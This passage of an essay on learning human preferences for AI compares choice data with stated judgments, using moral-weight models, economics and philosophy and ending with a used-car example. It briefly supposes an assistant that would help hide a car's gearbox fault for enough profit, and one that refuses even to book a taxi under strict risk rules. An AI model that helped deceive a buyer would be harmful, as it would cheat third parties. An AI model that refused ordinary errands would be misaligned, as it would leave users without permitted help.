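The woman's answers show that her price is probably above €200, but the penalty determines how far above €200 the estimate falls. More people like her would hardly help, since a thousand of them giving the same 21 answers would raise the second estimate only from €320 to €451. If the developer also has to estimate *s*, the answers reveal even less about her price, because prices of €201 and €50,000 fit a perfectly consistent person's answers equally well.

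Lexical priority, where no amount of profit outweighs a moral concern, fits too, but the model can only give the woman a large *w*. An AI system that learned from her would therefore help someone hide the fault if the profit were high enough.

Including people who accept some offers produces a finite estimate, but it doesn't show how people would respond to offers larger than those tested. The curve fitted to the private Bonn data implies that only about one person in 6,000 would refuse €1,000. That may be right, but nobody was offered more than €200, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

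A designer can build lexical priority into a model by hand, so that one value always outranks another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, such as honesty or profit, combines these evaluations as far as possible, and then decides. The second stage can add the values with weights, give one lexical priority over another, or keep one within fixed limits while maximizing the rest.

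The choice matters most when harm is possible but very unlikely. Say an errand is worth €1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. If the assistant weights an injury at €50,000, the risk counts for 5 cents and it runs the errand. If avoiding injury has strict lexical priority, it refuses the errand, and it would also refuse to book a taxi, because any ride carries some risk of injury. A limit on acceptable risk avoids this, but someone has to decide where to set it.

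### One moral weight and several biases

A developer with answers from several sources can fit them all together instead of pooling them. Different kinds of harm have no common unit, so each kind *j* gets its own moral weight w_j, which is the same in every source. Each source *k*, such as a questionnaire or a set of observed real choices, gets its own bias b_k and its own consistency s_k. The chance that someone in source *k* refuses *m* euros to do harm *j* is then

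1/(1 + e^(−s_k(w_j + b_k − m)))

This extends the method economists use to combine surveys with real payments. As in that method, we can estimate only the sum of w_j and b_k from one source alone.

Suppose people filling in a questionnaire typically want €300 to hide the gearbox fault, and people in an experiment with real money typically want €80 to keep a wallet they found. The true price for hiding the fault could be €300 if questionnaires have no bias, or €50 if they inflate prices by €250. The data fit both answers equally well because the two sources have no question in common.

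If the questionnaire also included the wallet, and people there wanted €230 to keep it, the questionnaire would be exaggerating by €150 on that question, which would put the gearbox at €150 too. The sources don't all have to share the same question, as long as a chain of shared questions connects them. For example, annotators and the questionnaire could share one question, and the questionnaire and the real choices another. If the harm came in measured amounts, such as numbers of shocks, the way prices rose with each extra shock would also help, but only if people exaggerated by the same sum however many shocks there were.

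Overlap between the sources shows how far apart they are, but not which is right. Adding €50 to every weight and subtracting €50 from every bias leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to choose one source and assume its bias is zero. If that source is the private price list in Bonn, the other three groups exaggerate by 0.42, 0.58 and 1.01 in log-odds. If it is the observed list, the people who chose in private understated the weight.

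*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which explain what people did, from normative preferences, which represent their true interests. Structural estimation is one of the six methods it describes for inferring normative preferences from revealed ones. The method starts with a model of behavior that includes people's errors and impulses, then adds explicit assumptions about which parts of the model reflect their true interests. For example, an economist might respect how people feel about risk but disregard their impatience. The paper notes that the method requires a lot of resources and that a mistake in the model can make the result wrong.

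In the Bonn data, adding one correction for price lists to another for being observed does not accurately predict choices made on an observed list. In private, switching from a single offer to a list lowered the log-odds of giving up €100 by 0.42. With a single offer, being observed raised them by 0.15. Together, these effects predict that 52% of people would give up €100 on an observed list, but 72% did. A developer would need a separate bias term for each combination of method and audience, and the survey evidence on public goods suggests that the bias can also depend on what the question is about.

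A deeper problem is that the same actions could come from someone pursuing their preferences or from someone with the opposite preferences who systematically acts against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing this. Nobody thinks a woman eating her lunch wants not to eat, but ruling that out requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, because preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough.

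### The case for trusting what people do

The first argument for using real choices is that people have to give something up when they make them. Beshears and colleagues say economists have traditionally rejected what people report about themselves because it is usually "only cheap talk". They give an example of how little such statements can predict. At one company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their pension contributions within two months, but almost none did.

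Choices are also compact and easy to use. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, a standard economic formula with one number for each person's attitude to risk, plus Bradley-Terry-style noise, predicted 75% of new choices from 13 earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well with the same 13. Choices were the better guide overall, but this varied from person to person. Choices were better for 46% of people and written instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest.

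The most serious objection is that real choices can also be mistakes, or depend on details that nobody would defend. Laibson (2010) gives figures for a typical American firm with a workplace pension. After a year, 40% of workers were members when they had to sign up themselves, 50% when they had a simple box to tick, 70% when the firm required everyone to choose, and 90% when it enrolled people unless they opted out. In log-odds, the rates range from −0.41 to 2.20, a wider spread than the one in Bonn, and the stakes were people's retirement savings. Laibson asks which of these rates is the normative preference.

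Two real choices by the same person can contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings her 6 units of benefit a day afterwards. A week ahead, she halves both, so the benefit is worth 3 to her and the effort 2, and she is glad to commit. When the day comes, the effort counts as the full 4 while the benefit still counts as 3, so she doesn't do the task. Her choice would reveal a preference for doing the task if she had signed a binding contract the week before, and a preference against it if she hadn't.

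Defenders of choice data can reply that these errors occur under recognizable conditions. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs: accepting a default, complexity, lack of experience, marketing by someone with an interest in the outcome, and consequences spread over time. A participant in Bonn who took the €100 made an active choice between two fairly simple options, and no company was trying to sell her either. She had probably never faced such an offer before, and the cash would come sooner than the benefit to the patients. Even so, by this test her choice is better evidence of her preferences than most people's pension plans are of theirs.

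Bénabou and colleagues argue that people's bids, including whatever they pay to look good, are the right measure for predicting or changing behavior, but can be far too high as a measure of what a public good is worth. This is because, in their model, people who gain reputation by giving do so at the expense of those who don't give, and these gains and losses cancel out across society.

### The case for trusting what people endorse

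If someone takes a bribe and regrets it, her choice shows that the bribe was tempting. It doesn't show that the money was a good reason to take it, or that she would want an assistant to take bribes for her. This is the main argument for learning from people's considered judgments.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest hoped he would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit the platform at all. During a visit, the impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it; otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay or leave. They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's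 actual ones.

Suppose a woman wants to watch five videos on average. Each is worth 2 units more to her than anything else she could do with the time, for a total of 10. Every video beyond those wastes time worth 1 unit.

| Chance that a video draws her into the next | Videos watched | What she gains from a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 24 if she came | −9, so she stays away |

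A platform that measured only viewing time would choose the second row over the first. That choice would look like a success until she deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make her happy, so the harm comes entirely from mistaking what she does for what she wants.

Critics can say that this view assumes what it needs to prove. In the chips example it's obvious which self to side with, but €100 is more than a temptation to a student who is behind on her rent. It's easy to be generous on reflection when no money is at stake. People answering a questionnaire may also know how they'd like to be without knowing what they would have to give up, so an assistant that followed their answers could keep sacrificing their interests for principles they would drop if they knew.

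Researchers could include the cost in the question by recording real choices and, a month later, asking a sample of the people whether they would want an assistant to choose the same way for them. The sample would have to include people who refused the money as well as those who took it, because asking only the takers would not reveal regret about being too generous. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest something similar for platforms. Satisfaction surveys yield far too little data to guide every decision, but they can show whether people are happier after longer visits. If so, the platform can rely on its huge store of behavioral data. If not, it should trust that data less.

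People's actions can also show regret. Beshears and colleagues cite figures from around 2000 in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying, which suggests that the wish to quit was more than talk. They conclude that statements shouldn't be taken at face value, but that it would be strange to work out what is good for people without considering what they say. They also point out that people use behavior as well as words to make an impression, as the observed groups in Bonn did.

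Another defense of judgments made with nothing at stake applies particularly to annotators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators are mostly judging whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it is harmless or follows the instructions, rather than expressing their own preferences. Similarly, a judge at a dog show doesn't have to want the winning dog. If this is right, we can't fault a rating because the person giving it had nothing to lose.

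This answers only part of the worry about hypothetical feedback. An annotator doesn't need money at stake to tell that an answer encourages theft. But if she has to say whether a user should give up €400 to be honest with a stranger, she is judging how much money honesty is worth, and it is easy to be strict when the money isn't hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that annotators who don't notice a kind of harm, such as some forms of discrimination, will train AI systems that cause it.

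### Keeping both

A preference learner may need to infer two rankings for each person rather than one. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), held that everyone has both personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behavior and give extra weight to oneself, family and friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and they guide a person's thinking only in the "possibly very rare" moments when she makes herself take an impartial view.

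Harsanyi proposed a test for telling them apart. To judge between two societies morally, a person should imagine an equal chance of ending up in any position in each. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest average utility,

(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_n)/n

where each U is how well off one of the *n* people would be. The same test works for two people. Suppose a deal earns a man €500 and costs a stranger €800, and that a euro matters equally to both. If he counts the stranger's losses at 40% of his own, his personal preferences favor the deal, since €500 is more than €320. With an equal chance of being either person, he would lose €150 on average, so his moral preferences are against it.

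People with moral preferences of this sort make a weighted tradeoff, opposing the deal at €500 and favoring it at €900. So even a developer who ignored people's behavior and learned only their impartial judgments wouldn't necessarily end up with absolute rules.

The economist Amartya Sen agreed that one ranking is not enough. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" to have no use for the distinctions between their interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. He complained that economists expect a single ranking to represent all four.

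But Sen also saw a gap in Harsanyi's scheme. As *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains, a person with two rankings has no guidance when they conflict, which is when he needs it. Sen's solution was to rank the rankings. A man might act on a selfish ranking, wish he acted on a fairer one, and have no desire to act on a saintly one that would require him to give away his house. His ranking of these three expresses his moral view better than any one of them does.

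A stated wish to be more generous is at least as hard to test as a promise to refuse a bribe, but some people risk money to act on such wishes. Beshears and colleagues mention a business that lets customers sign contracts under which they lose money if they break their own resolutions. An experimenter could do something similar for moral choices by letting people pay a few euros to remove a tempting offer before they see it. Anyone who paid would show which of their rankings they wanted to act on.

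In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the philosopher R. M. Hare suggests a different way to settle the conflict, which is to separate everyday moral thinking from a slower kind that weighs all the consequences. He argues that good parents give their children firm principles that they can't break without "the greatest repugnance", because people under pressure lack the time and information to calculate, and they deceive themselves in their own favor. People use the slower kind of thinking to choose those principles, and to decide what to do when the principles conflict or the case is very unusual.

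If Hare is right, a sensible person can refuse some things at any price and still weigh tradeoffs. She refuses €200 to hide the gearbox fault without calculating, but if asked why people should be brought up to respond that way, she points to the consequences. A preference learner would learn the rule from her refusals and would learn from her reasons when to make exceptions. The drawback for a developer is that, in Hare's account, parents have to know which principles are good before they teach them.

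Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would aim at neither ranking. They think a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on together. Such an assistant respects a user's values, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and may refuse to harm others. They give the example of users who would personally enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. If most users say they would, a developer learns what users would like, but not whether it would be right to provide it. This position seems the most reasonable one where a third person stands to lose, since even an accurate measure of a user's true interests leaves that person out. But developers would still need people to say what they expect of a good assistant, and people give up nothing by answering that question either.

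### A failing gearbox

A man asks an assistant to write an advertisement for his car that doesn't mention its failing gearbox. He expects the omission to get him €400 more, and the buyer will face a €900 repair bill. The table gives invented figures for the share of people in each source who favor an honest advertisement.

| Source | Favor honesty | Reward of honesty minus hiding the fault |
|---|---|---|
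| Clicks from sellers who asked for this kind of help | 30% | −0.85 |
| What sellers did with real money at stake | 40% | −0.41 |
| Unpaid annotators comparing two answers | 85% | 1.73 |
| Sellers asked what they would do | 95% | 2.94 |

A reward model trained on either of the first two sources would favor hiding the fault, and one trained on either of the other two would favor honesty. None of the four sources records the buyer's preferences. Harsanyi's test takes the buyer's interests into account, because someone with an equal chance of being either party would lose €250 on average if the seller hid the fault.

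Suppose the developer had instead used the refusals of the woman with 21 offers, who never agreed to hide a fault for any sum. At €400, an assistant with a fitted weight of €232 or €320 would write the dishonest advertisement, while one with a weight of €407 or €495 would decline. Whether the buyer got cheated would therefore depend on the penalty on large weights. For a request like this, a rule against helping to deceive a buyer is safer than any of the four estimates.

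The sellers' real choices are still useful to an assistant that follows such a rule, because they show that the man's temptation is ordinary and that being honest means giving up something he cares about. A lecture probably won't do much good, but the assistant could offer to write an honest advertisement that emphasizes the car's good points, and suggest selling to a garage that can replace the gearbox cheaply.

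A month later the man is buying a car himself, and asks whether he can take the seller's word that the gearbox is fine. An assistant that had learned only from what sellers say they would do would expect 95% of those with a bad gearbox to admit it, and might tell him an inspection is unnecessary. An assistant that had learned from what sellers did would expect 40% to admit it, and would tell him to pay a mechanic to inspect the car first.
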